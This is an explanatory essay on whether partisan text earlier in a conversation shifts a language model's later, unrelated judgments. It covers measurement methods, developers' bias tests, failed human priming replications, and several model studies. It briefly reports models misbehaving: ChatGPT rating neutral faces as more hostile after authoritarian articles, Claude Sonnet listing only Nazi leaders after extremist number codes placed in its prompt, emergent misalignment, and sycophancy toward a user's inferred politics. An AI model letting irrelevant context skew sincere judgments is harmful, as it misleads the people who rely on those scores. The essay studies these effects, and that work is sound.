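# Does a political stance set early in a conversation change a language model's later, unrelated judgments?

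## What counts as spillover from a political stance

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. People use these assistants for work in which a political lean would matter, such as screening job applications or moderating posts. The same assistants will also argue a party's case or speak as a partisan character if asked. Spillover is a change in a model's later judgment caused by earlier political text that is irrelevant to that judgment. Suppose a recruiter has a model draft a speech against immigration and then score a CV. If the speech changes the score, that is spillover. The recruiter would probably not notice, because they would not see the score the model would have given without the speech.

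### Why earlier text still counts

For each new reply, the software passes the model the conversation so far, and the model computes its answer from all of it. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source (OpenAI, 2025). Engineers usually store intermediate results to save computation, but the reply still depends on the whole text. A partisan essay from ten minutes ago is therefore still part of the input when the model answers a new question.

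A model's context is all the text it receives for a given reply. A turn is one message from the user or one answer from the model. A system prompt usually comes before the first turn. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes it as the overarching instructions that precede any conversation, and users often cannot see it. A persona is a character that an instruction tells the model to adopt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its model Claude, gives the example of "Aria from TechCorp", a persona that an operator (a business building a product on the model) might set up. A persona can also consist of a party affiliation.

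Developers can send the model any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. A researcher can therefore insert a partisan essay into the conversation, labelled as the model's own earlier turn, and give every model under test the same essay. Truncation also matters for experiments. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts are gone. A stance from early in a very long chat may no longer be in the input, though later turns that it shaped may still be there.

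### Where the stance comes from, and what comes after it

The framing, meaning the earlier text that introduces the stance, can enter the context in four ways.

A standing persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person that still applies during the later task. A typical case is a system prompt that begins "You are a conservative Republican" and stays in place while the model labels posts. If the labels shift, the model may just be following the instruction.

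An ended stance belongs to a task that is already finished. For example, a user asks for an op-ed in favour of a wealth tax, gets it, and moves on to something else. The request and the op-ed remain in the conversation, but no instruction to be left-wing still applies. The difference between an ended stance and a standing persona depends on the wording of the request, which is often ambiguous. "Write as a socialist" could apply to one op-ed or to the rest of the conversation.

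Sometimes the model has only read political text, such as a manifesto the user pasted in or a partisan article from a web search, and nobody has asked it to take a side. Any influence on later answers would then be priming, an effect of exposure alone. Anthropic classes documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and wants Claude to treat instructions inside them as information, not commands.

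Finally, the stance may be one the model infers that the user holds. For example, a user mentions canvassing for a candidate, and the model's later answers lean towards that candidate's side. This is a form of sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe or want.

In a real conversation, a request for an op-ed supporting a wealth tax is also evidence about the user's politics. If the model's later judgments drift left, the cause could be either the op-ed or the model's guess about the user. An experimenter can separate these causes by having the user say that the op-ed is for a debate class or that they disagree with it.

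The type of later task matters as much. An openly political task asks for a position on a policy, party or candidate. A politically sensitive task uses a standard that does not mention party, such as a platform's definition of hate speech or the accuracy of a headline, but people with different politics tend to apply that standard differently. A non-political task, such as scoring a CV, rating a face or adding up a sum, has no obvious connection to politics. The boundaries between these categories are blurry too. For example, scoring a CV becomes politically sensitive if the CV lists a year with a campaign group.

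Crossing the sources with the tasks gives twelve combinations, here with an example of each.

| Source of the stance | Openly political task | Politically sensitive task | Non-political task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing persona | A model told to be a progressive activist rates a tax plan | The same persona labels posts as hateful or acceptable | The same persona scores a CV |
| Ended stance | After writing an essay for gun rights, the model compares two candidates' platforms | After the essay, it judges whether a headline is accurate | After the essay, it adds a column of figures |
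| Political text only read | After a manifesto, the model answers a survey question on abortion | After the manifesto, it summarises a report on a protest | After the manifesto, it rates how trustworthy a face looks |
| User's politics, as inferred | A user who canvasses for a party asks whose housing policy is better | The same user asks whether a post breaks a forum's rules | The same user asks for a grade on a chemistry answer |

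A shift of the same size means different things in different cells. In the top left, a model with a progressive persona that favors a progressive tax plan is doing what it was asked to do, so the shift shouldn't count as spillover. If writing a gun-rights essay changes how the model later handles a column of figures, that shift does count, because nobody asked for it. Most experiments keep a persona in force throughout, so they belong in the top row. Few test a stance that has ended, though this is probably the more common situation for an ordinary user who asks for one partisan text and then moves on to other work.

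### Measuring the shift

Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The quantity of interest is therefore an average over many runs. Take one item *x*, say a particular post, and two framings, A and B. Write *J* for the judgment as a number. The effect of the framing on that item is the difference in expected judgment:

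effect(*x*) = E[*J* | *x*, A] − E[*J* | *x*, B]

The item stays word for word the same, and only the earlier text changes. For a yes-or-no judgment, *J* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its expectation is the probability of a yes.

The measured spillover depends on which condition is used for comparison. Suppose a model removes a borderline post 40% of the time with no political text, 34% after a left-wing framing, and 30% after a right-wing one. The two framings differ by only 4 percentage points, but both make the model more lenient than the neutral baseline, by 6 and 10 points respectively. An experiment with only the two partisan conditions would show the 4-point gap but miss the larger effect that both framings share.

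For judgments with several possible answers, a difference in averages can hide a change. Suppose a model gives a CV 3 out of 5 every time under framing A, and under framing B gives it 2 half the time and 4 the other half. The mean is 3 in both cases, yet no answer under B matches any answer under A. Total variation distance picks this up. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

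TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities of answer *k* under the two framings. For the CV it comes to ½ × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, the maximum. With two options it reduces to the change in the probability of either one. If the model removes the post 30% of the time under one framing and 34% under the other, it keeps the post 70% and 66% of the time, and the distance is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. On a million such posts that would mean 40,000 more removals.

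Total variation distance measures how much the answers changed, but not whether they moved left or right, or whether they improved. It also never falls below zero, so chance alone pushes it up. With 100 answers per framing and a true removal rate of 30% in both, the two measured rates will still differ by about 0.05 on average. A result therefore needs to be compared with the noise floor, which is the difference between two runs under identical conditions. The signed effect does show direction, but opposite changes can cancel out when it is averaged. If a framing makes the model harsher on posts from one party and softer on posts from the other, the average over all posts can be zero even though the distance on each post is large.

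### When a shift is an error

Whether a measured shift in the model's output is a mistake depends on what the person wanted from the later judgment and whether the earlier text should have affected it.

Earlier text is sometimes relevant to a later judgment. An article that explains a new coded slur is political text, and a model that has read it should label posts containing the slur differently. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister. Claude may stay more wary for the rest of the interaction, even if the user then says it was a joke or asks for something else, because the request is evidence about how they would use later help. But a request for an essay on tax policy gives a model no evidence about a stranger's CV, so it shouldn't change how the model judges that CV.

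It is harder to tell how much of a conversation a stance is meant to cover. A novelist who sets up a reactionary senator as a character may well want the senator's opinion of everything, including a fictional intern's CV. Someone who asked for one partisan essay most likely wanted the stance only in that essay. Users usually don't specify the scope, so the model has to rely on a default.

Developers have written down what those defaults should be. OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective unless the user directs otherwise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the Spec's user-level rules. Under the October 2025 version, hints in the context can override the weakest rules, called "guidelines", but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. On that reading, ChatGPT can set objectivity aside to write a partisan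 essay the user requests, but should return to it when later asked to score a CV, because that request contains no such instruction. A guess about the user's politics would not override the default either.

However, the same version also tells the model to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies, where that is plausible, when it is hard to tell a follow-up question from a new subject. A later message can still supersede an earlier instruction by making it irrelevant, for example by changing the subject. Leaning towards earlier context seems right for a persona, but it leaves some room for the stance of an essay the user has already received to affect later answers.

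OpenAI published a newer version on 29 October 2026, with a section on context that comes closer to the problem. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes the section's central sentence, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". A request made in one setting should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and preferences that the model infers may never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This last aim is close to the definition of the effect above, because it compares the answer a user received with the one they would have received without the extra context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the section as telling the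 model to use context but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. He finds the new Spec similar overall to the old one.

Anthropic wants Claude by default to be seen as "fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum", to offer balanced information and to keep unsolicited political opinions to itself. Operators may change these defaults, for instance to get one-sided material for debate practice. The constitution also distinguishes sincere assertions, which are claims presented as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so its one-sidedness does not violate honesty norms. A CV score or a hate-speech label is normally sincere, because the person who asked for it intends to rely on it. This distinction helps tell error from obedience, because spillover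 does harm when a position that everyone understood as performance affects a judgment that someone takes at face value. It also suggests a limit on standing personas, since the applicant does not know about a persona even if the recruiter who set it up does.

The models meet these aims unevenly. OpenAI reports 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on its own tests of the whole Spec.

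### How developers test for political bias

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test for political bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, a US executive order that July was meant to keep "woke" AI out of government, and it was unclear how companies could show that they complied. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". The neutral question on the border concerns its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

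GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without good reason

The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, showed the most bias, with worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's reference answers also scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. In a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies showed signs of political bias, though most of that traffic was not politically slanted.

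The standard behind the test, that "objectivity should be invariant to prompt slant", is close to the standard for spillover. But the slant is in the same message as the question, so the test measures how a model handles a loaded question, not how that question affects the next task. The grading would also miss most spillover outside politics, because the grader reads only one reply. That is enough to spot a one-sided paragraph about the border, but detecting that a CV got a 6 when it would otherwise have got a 7 requires comparing replies with and without the slant.

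Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compares how a model handles two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as a case for Democratic and a case for Republican healthcare policy. A grader checks whether both requests got equally good help. Over 1,350 pairs, Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 Maverick at 66%. All of these models have since been superseded. Anthropic also found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness, which is some evidence that standing instructions matter, at least for openly political tasks. The test scores single responses to short prompts, so there is no earlier turn from which a stance could carry over. To test for spillover, one would move the two opposing requests into an earlier turn and end both conversations with an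 identical question.

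## Political priming experiments with people

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people for decades, and studies of language models borrow both the design and the word "priming". A large replication did not reproduce two well-known political results from the human research, and the reasons are relevant to interpreting results from models.

### The design

Participants first encounter the prime, the material whose influence the researchers want to measure. They then do a second task that seems unrelated, such as a survey on social issues. A randomly assigned control group does the same tasks without the prime or with a neutral substitute. Finally, the researchers ask participants what they thought the study was about, because people who guess the purpose may play along or deliberately resist, and either would distort the comparison.

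Researchers usually express the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread within a group:

*d* = (mean of primed group − mean of control group) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.5, the average person in the primed group scores higher than about 69% of the control group.

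### Flags and money

Carter, Ferguson and Hassin (2011), in *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism*, reported that briefly seeing a flag once moved both Republicans and Democrats to the right. They recruited 396 people for the first experiment through social networking sites, according to Improbable Research's *Psychology discovery* (2013), and later counted 183 participants after exclusions. Shortly before the 2008 presidential election, participants rated how likely they were to vote for Barack Obama or John McCain. Half of the questionnaires had a small American flag in the top left corner, and the rest had nothing there.

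National Geographic's *Seeing an American flag can shift voters towards Republicanism* reports that after the election, 73% of the flag group said they had voted for Obama, compared with 84% of the control group. Eight months after seeing the flag, the flag group was still less happy with Obama's performance, though only a third of the original sample answered that last survey. About 90% of people said a flag would not affect their vote.

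In the second experiment, 70 people estimated the time of day in four photographs. The task was a pretext for showing the primed group a flag, which appeared in two of their photographs. Participants then gave their views on issues such as abortion and gun control, and the primed group was more conservative (*d* = 0.50).

*Mere Exposure to Money Increases Endorsement of Free-Market Systems and Social Inequality* (Caruso, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments on a similar idea. In the first, 30 adults read instructions over a faint picture of $100 bills or over a version too blurred to recognise. They then rated eight statements about the fairness of American society, such as "Most policies serve the greater good", from 1 to 7. The money group averaged 4.96 and the control group 3.99. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so *d* was 0.80.

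Two more experiments replaced the picture with a word puzzle. Participants rearranged words into phrases, and in the money condition half the phrases concerned money. Among 168 people, those in the money condition agreed more that people get what they deserve (*d* = 0.44). Among 80 people in a university dining hall, those in the money condition were more accepting of some social groups dominating others (*d* = 0.51). The fourth experiment used the picture again, with 275 online workers. Support for free markets was higher in the money condition among Americans but not among other nationalities.

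In the last experiment, 92 museum visitors answered a concrete policy question about whether kidneys for transplant should go to needy patients first or to whoever could pay. Among Americans who stated a preference, 37% of the money group chose whoever could pay, compared with none of the control group. Caruso and colleagues report no check on whether participants guessed the purpose of any of the five experiments.

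These samples are small for effects of this kind. With 15 people in each of two groups, the measured *d* has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Any significant result from the first money experiment would therefore have looked large, whatever the true effect was.

### The Many Labs replication

In the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated experiments on 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 groups. Each participant did all the short experiments in a web browser, in random order except for a test of attitudes to maths, which came last. To test the flag effect, the team repeated the photograph experiment with the original images. To test the money effect, it repeated the experiment with the $100 bills, in nearly identical form for Americans.

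Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, and an eleventh replicated weakly. The other two, the flag and money effects, did not replicate. The table compares them with an effect of question order, which did replicate. The 99% intervals give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Effect | Original *d* | Many Labs *d* (99% interval) | People in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
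| Flag in photographs, then political views | 0.50 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | 4,896 (US only) |
| Picture of money, then fairness of society | 0.80 | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.04) | 6,333 |
| Order of two questions about foreign reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.37) | 6,276 |

Each of the two primes produced a significant result in only one group of participants, which is no more than would be expected by chance. The one significant flag result was in the liberal direction. Results varied between groups no more than sampling error would predict, so there is little sign that the primes worked in some places but not others.

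### The original authors' replies

The journal printed several responses to the project. In one, *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer pointed out that most of the 13 effects were tested with a single scenario or set of materials, no matter how many laboratories repeated them. Their own effect had replicated well, so they were not defending a failed result.

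Ferguson, Carter and Hassin, who ran the original flag study, accepted that their finding had not replicated but argued that Many Labs had not faithfully rerun their experiment. Obama was by then in his fifth year as president, so the flag might have called up different associations. The participants also differed, and many had already done other tasks that mentioned the United States. Klein and colleagues replied to the last point that the roughly 420 people who did the flag task first showed no effect either.

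Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020), in *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined*, pooled all 33 of their own flag studies from 2006 to 2016, with 9,656 participants. Only two of the studies had been published before. The average effect was 0.038 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect seemed to fall over time, from about 0.20 in 2006, by 0.027 a year.

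Carter and colleagues favour the explanation that the effect was real and faded as the flag lost its Republican associations under Obama, though they call a false positive plausible. Their trend line reaches zero at the end of 2013, within months of the Many Labs data collection, so a null result there fits both explanations. The trend remains without the two published studies, which supports a real decline, though only just (*p* = 0.049). But the early studies were small, and the trend is no longer significant once the analysis allows for the switch from in-person to online surveys. The researchers also concede that wishful thinking probably influenced which two studies they chose to publish in 2011, and that they would not choose that way today.

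A second test of the money results was no more successful. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris, in *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?* (2015), repeated four of the experiments with large samples and found an average *d* of 0.03. They later learned that the original team had also obtained several null results in that research. Kathleen Vohs, one of the original authors, defended the wider field in *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, a review of ten years of experiments. She discussed factors that predict when priming works and that might explain why the two teams' results differed. Such factors may exist, but the experiments so far give little reason to think that briefly seeing a flag or a banknote changes people's political views.

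### Why question order holds up better

Survey researchers have long known that one question can change the answer to the next. In 1950, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist countries should let in American reporters, and whether America should let in communist ones. People were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first answered the question about American reporters. Klein and colleagues replicated the experiment, asking American participants about North Korea instead of communist countries, and found a somewhat larger effect than in the original. Taken individually, about a third of the 36 groups showed the effect clearly, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

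This is probably because the two questions involve the same principle. Someone who says that North Korea should admit American reporters, and then says that the United States should not admit North Korean ones, is applying a double standard and can see it. Seeing a banknote behind the instructions gives people no such reason to change their minds about whether society is fair.

Other Many Labs results fit this pattern. When participants received a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, their estimates moved towards it, with a *d* above 1. That number concerned the same quantity they had to judge. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and one pair of survey questions is weak evidence for a general rule about relatedness. Partisan bias in selecting job candidates is also different, because the applicant's politics are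 part of what people are judging.

If relatedness matters for models too, writing an essay for gun rights should affect a model's later comparison of candidates' platforms more than its work on a column of figures. It is also harder to call a shift a mistake when the questions are related. The first reporter question may remind people of a principle they hold, which could lead them to think through their second answer more carefully.

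Question order also resembles an ended stance in that the respondents had given an answer of their own, whereas people in the flag and money experiments had only seen something. Carter and colleagues used a similar idea to explain the eight-month result. They supposed that the flag nudged people's stated voting intention, that the intention influenced the vote, and that people who had voted for McCain were later less pleased with Obama. They did not think that people still had the flag in mind. A model that has written a partisan essay likewise has earlier words of its own that it could be consistent with, which is one reason to test the effect of writing an essay separately from the effect of reading one.

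### What carries over to models

Researchers generally assume that a prime's direct effect on a person can fade within a couple of minutes, so Carter and colleagues preferred to analyse answers given soon after the flag. A model's prime stays in its input word for word unless the input is truncated, so forgetting cannot explain the lack of an effect.

Experiments are also much easier to repeat with a model than with people. A person who has seen the flag cannot unsee it, so researchers must compare different people and rely on chance to make the groups alike. Carter and colleagues left two studies out of their main analysis because the groups already differed in party or ideology before the flag appeared. The same model can judge the same CV with and without the partisan text, thousands of times, at little cost. The flag researchers could not return to 2008 to rerun their study, but anyone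 with a saved copy of an old model can rerun an old test on it, which rules out a changed political climate as the reason for a different result. If only the developer hosts the model, this works only until the developer withdraws that version.

Running one prompt on one model a thousand times is closer to asking one person the same question a thousand times than to asking a thousand people. It gives a precise answer about that prompt and that model. Monin and Oppenheimer illustrate the problem with their own experiment, in which people imagine seeing a man roll three sixes and guess how long he has been rolling. Thirty of the 36 Many Labs groups reproduced the result, but they all used the same dice scenario. In an earlier study, Monin and Oppenheimer had used 16 situations involving chance, and the effect appeared overall but was stronger in some situations and absent in others. They consider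 four versions too few to generalise from and give 30 as an example of a large set. A study of political spillover in language models would similarly need many partisan texts, many items to judge and several models.

Changes in a model's judgments are easier to interpret in points or percentages than as Cohen's *d*. In studies of people, the standard deviation used to calculate *d* mostly reflects differences between individuals, but for repeated runs of one model on one item, it reflects only the randomness in the model's answers, which can be tiny. If a model's average score for a CV rises from 7.0 to 7.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* is 1. That would be a huge effect in a psychology journal but would hardly matter to an applicant.

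Being able to rerun an experiment quickly also makes selective reporting easier. The flag researchers accumulated their unpublished studies over a decade, while someone testing a model could try 20 prompts in an afternoon. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, on average one would look significant at the 5% level. Readers therefore need to know how many prompts a researcher tried.

Even a solid priming effect in a model may not mean that the model works as people do. Suppose a model gives more conservative survey answers after a description of a flag. Its training text probably included remarks linking flags with Republicans, and perhaps the 2011 paper and press coverage of it. The model could be reproducing that association or the published finding, and would then show an effect that thousands of people in Many Labs did not. Asking the model whether it guessed the purpose of the experiment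 would not settle this, because its reply may not describe how it arrived at the earlier answers. The failures to find the effect in people are equally weak evidence that models are unaffected, so the question needs experiments on models themselves.

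## Unrelated tasks after a model has read or written political text

In a few experiments, researchers have given a model political or otherwise loaded text and then asked it for something else, with no persona still active. The earlier text can clearly change the later answers, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that it matters whether the text leans left or right. A study with a truly unrelated later task found nearly the same effect for left-wing and right-wing articles. The largest shift between opposite stances comes from a study that asked about the same subject twice.

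### Authoritarian articles and neutral faces

In January 2026 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies how extreme ideas spread online, and the University of Miami published a study of ChatGPT. ChatGPT read an article with a left-wing or right-wing authoritarian message. It then rated a set of statements and, in a separate test, how hostile people looked in pictures of neutral faces. Its hostility ratings rose by 7.9% after the left-wing article and 9.3% after the right-wing one.

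Nobody asked ChatGPT to agree with the article or to keep it in mind while looking at the faces. If the article caused the rise, then text the model had only read affected a task with no obvious connection to politics.

Horder (2026) adds some detail about the study in *I don’t trust AI’s built-in ‘safety systems’*, a Spectator column hostile to AI in general. ChatGPT had correctly called the faces neutral before it saw the political text. Most of the psychological variables stayed fairly constant, but ChatGPT echoed extreme political content, and authoritarian content most of all. Horder is alarmed by the study but calls it small and its conclusions tentative.

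Horder quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is "built to follow user instructions within our safety guardrails". That may be a reasonable explanation for the model's responses to the statements. Someone who pastes in a manifesto and then asks for opinions might want opinions that match it, and the model has to guess. But the reply doesn't explain the model's judgments of the faces, because an article about politics contains no instruction on how to read a stranger's expression.

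The statements are also weaker evidence because models take up authoritarian positions very readily. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), a paper on software for giving psychological questionnaires to language models, describes work with the Neuropolitics Lab at the University of Edinburgh. The lab gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok standard questionnaires on right-wing and left-wing authoritarianism. Without a political persona, the models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism. With an extreme right-wing persona, they scored unrealistically high. Those models were following a standing instruction, so their high scores aren't spillover. But a model that starts with such a low score has a lot of room to rise after reading an article.

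The percentages for the faces are hard to interpret without the underlying ratings. A 7.9% rise in hostility would add about 0.16 points if ChatGPT had first rated a face 2 out of 7, but about 0.4 points if it had rated the face 5.

A bigger problem is that both articles raised the ratings, by amounts that differ by only 1.4 percentage points. Left-right stance is a poor explanation for an effect that is almost the same for opposite stances. Authoritarian articles also tend to be alarming, since they often describe enemies and call for their punishment. A model that has just processed one may be more likely to describe whatever comes next with words like "threatening". A news story about violent burglaries might have had the same effect.

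The most informative control would be an alarming article with no political content, matched to the political ones for length and for how threatening people find it. A calm article in favour of authoritarian rule, with no enemies in it, would complement it. The two explanations predict different results for these articles:

| Article read before the faces | If threat raises the ratings | If authoritarian ideas raise them |
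|---|---|---|
| Alarming and authoritarian, left or right | Rise | Rise |
| Alarming, no politics | Rise | No change |
| Calm and authoritarian | No change | Rise |
| Neutral, same length | No change | No change |

The published result is in the top row, where both explanations predict the same thing. If both are partly right, the two middle rows would each show a smaller rise. The neutral article is needed because rating the same picture twice could by itself change the rating. A repeated question can suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong.

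Even the full set of four would not show a difference between the effects of left-wing and right-wing stances unless the faces had captions that partisans read differently. For example, the same neutral face could be captioned as a police officer in one condition and a protester in another. A left-wing stance should then make the officer look more hostile, and a right-wing stance should do the same for the protester.

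Faces are also an awkward test because models already infer traits from them. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran 13 experiments with four models and nearly 8,000 trials, published in *PNAS Nexus*. GPT-4o reliably judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces, with no political text involved, and it extended such judgments to the faces of primates. A model may already rate a face that people consider neutral as a little hostile, so researchers need to compare its ratings of the same face with and without the political text.

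Horder writes that people also see hostility in neutral faces when primed to do so. This comparison adds little support because attempts to replicate the flag and money priming experiments failed.

### Separating content from format

Any text placed before a question can affect the answer through its meaning or merely through its presence and layout. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish these effects, using numbers in place of articles.

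Each prompt asked for 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. In most conditions, the prompt began with five short examples in which someone asks an assistant to think about a number and the assistant gives one. In one condition, all five numbers were codes with extremist associations, most of them white supremacist. Other sets had associations with crime and emergencies, with taboos, with good luck or with science fiction. For comparison, Abram used five numbers with no particular meaning, five nonsense words, and a prompt with no examples. Each model answered 100 times per condition, with the five items in random order. A program then sorted the guests into categories, some benign, such as scientists and activists, and some dark, such as authoritarians and Nazis.

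Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, chose much the same guests whatever the numbers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more dark figures after the extremist codes, and in a few runs it invited only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, also chose more dark and morally complex figures after the more loaded sets, but its increases were between a quarter and half the size of Sonnet's, and it never produced a list of Nazi leaders.

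Not all of this came from the meaning of the numbers. Sonnet's lists became darker in every condition that had examples, even the one with lucky numbers. After the nonsense words, it replied with more nonsense about 40% of the time and abandoned the dinner party. Write *D* for the number of dark guests in a reply. The total change from an empty prompt then splits into two parts:

E[*D* | codes] − E[*D* | no examples] = (E[*D* | codes] − E[*D* | meaningless numbers]) + (E[*D* | meaningless numbers] − E[*D* | no examples])

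The first bracket is the effect of content and the second is the effect of format. Abram mostly reports the left-hand side, the change from the empty prompt, which combines the two. The all-Nazi lists are good evidence that content matters for Sonnet, because layout alone seems unlikely to produce them. For the milder shifts, the meaningless numbers are the right baseline. The nonsense words are a worse baseline, at least for Sonnet, because a reply without any guests can't include dark ones.

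Even the content effect may not carry over to ordinary conversations. Examples in a prompt usually show a model a pattern to continue. Five examples of an assistant "thinking of" extremist codes imply a particular kind of character, and Sonnet may have kept writing as that character. A user who mentions one such number in passing, or pastes in an article about extremists, hasn't set up a similar character. A better test of everyday spillover would put the same codes in a user's document and remove the label that marks them as examples.

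Abram thinks Haiku was unaffected because it lacks the rich cultural associations that would link the codes to the guests, and that susceptibility grows with capability. The evidence for such a trend is thin, because the three models come from one company, Haiku belongs to an earlier version than the other two, and Opus, the most capable, moved less than the middle model. Abram suggests that Opus may have recognised the examples as irrelevant and mostly discounted them, or that its safety training may have blocked the worst answers. The difference matters for spillover because a model that discounts irrelevant text should also do so when it scores a CV, but one that merely avoids naming Nazis might still give a biased score, since a 6 in place of a 7 would not trigger any safeguard.

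An earlier experiment had found no effect of this kind. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that further training on insecure computer code could make models behave harmfully in unrelated tasks, which they called emergent misalignment. When they instead put up to 256 of the code examples in GPT-4o's prompt, without extra training, they saw no misalignment. Abram presents the dinner-party results as contrary to that finding and suggests that GPT-4o may not have been capable enough. But the two experiments also used different material. The extremist codes refer directly to Hitler, while insecure code has no obvious link to dictators, so both results could easily be right. Running the number prompts on GPT-4o, or the code prompts on Sonnet 4.6, would show whether the model or the material made the difference.

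A much smaller content effect appears in Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, an audit of social stereotypes in ten open models. The models are small and fairly old, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each test item offers two continuations of a short text, one stereotyped and one not. After a sentence about a nurse finishing a night shift, for instance, the next sentence begins with either "she" or "he". With ℓ₊ for the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the stereotyped continuation, and ℓ₋ for that of the other, the score is

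*S* = exp(ℓ₊) / (exp(ℓ₊) + exp(ℓ₋))

The English items averaged 0.536, where 0.5 means no preference. As a side check, Kumar put a sentence before every item saying everyone knows that common stereotypes about social groups are true. This raised the English score in all ten models, by 0.013 on average, and the French score in nine, by 0.007. A neutral sentence, or one saying that the stereotypes are false, changed the scores by less than 0.003.

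Kumar's scoring has no randomness, so an identical rerun reproduces every score. The neutral sentence measures the effect of adding an arbitrary sentence, and the shift in English is several times larger than that effect but still small. Just rewording the English items, which is how Kumar sets the noise floor, typically moved a model's average by about 0.008. Kumar concludes that the models give such a preamble little weight.

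The preamble is about stereotypes rather than party politics. It relates directly to what the test measures, which should have favoured a large effect. However, these scores record which sentence a model assigns a higher probability as plain text, and a chat assistant answering a user might react more or less strongly.

### Earlier tasks with no political content

Even a harmless earlier task can change later answers. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested how switching tasks mid-conversation affects a model's accuracy. They filled the earlier turns with one task, such as summarising news, and supplied the correct answer each time. Then they asked a different kind of question and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions without any history. The table shows the change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions after six earlier turns,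 as a percentage of the accuracy without history. The figures after ± are the paper's margins.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10 ± 11 | −8 ± 5 | −19 ± 1 | −23 ± 7 |
| Questions about tweets | −14 ± 12 | −8 ± 3 | −12 ± 4 | −8 ± 6 |
| Judging film reviews | +2 ± 4 | −9 ± 3 | −13 ± 5 | +12 ± 6 |

Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve cases, though several of the margins are wide. The changes are relative, so a 10% fall takes a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly down to 36%. When the later task was judging film reviews, switching from another task changed accuracy much less, from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 3%. All four models are long out of date, so the sizes of the changes are mainly of historical interest.

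Gupta and colleagues also proposed a measure that works when nobody knows the right answer. Let *r*\* be the answer that a model would give to a request *u* with no history, and *h* the earlier conversation. The measure is

τ = E[log (P(*r*\* | *u*) / P(*r*\* | *u*, *h*))]

A positive τ means the history makes the model's original answer less likely. The same calculation would work for a political history and a CV. The calculation requires the model's probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues could not get for the two OpenAI models.

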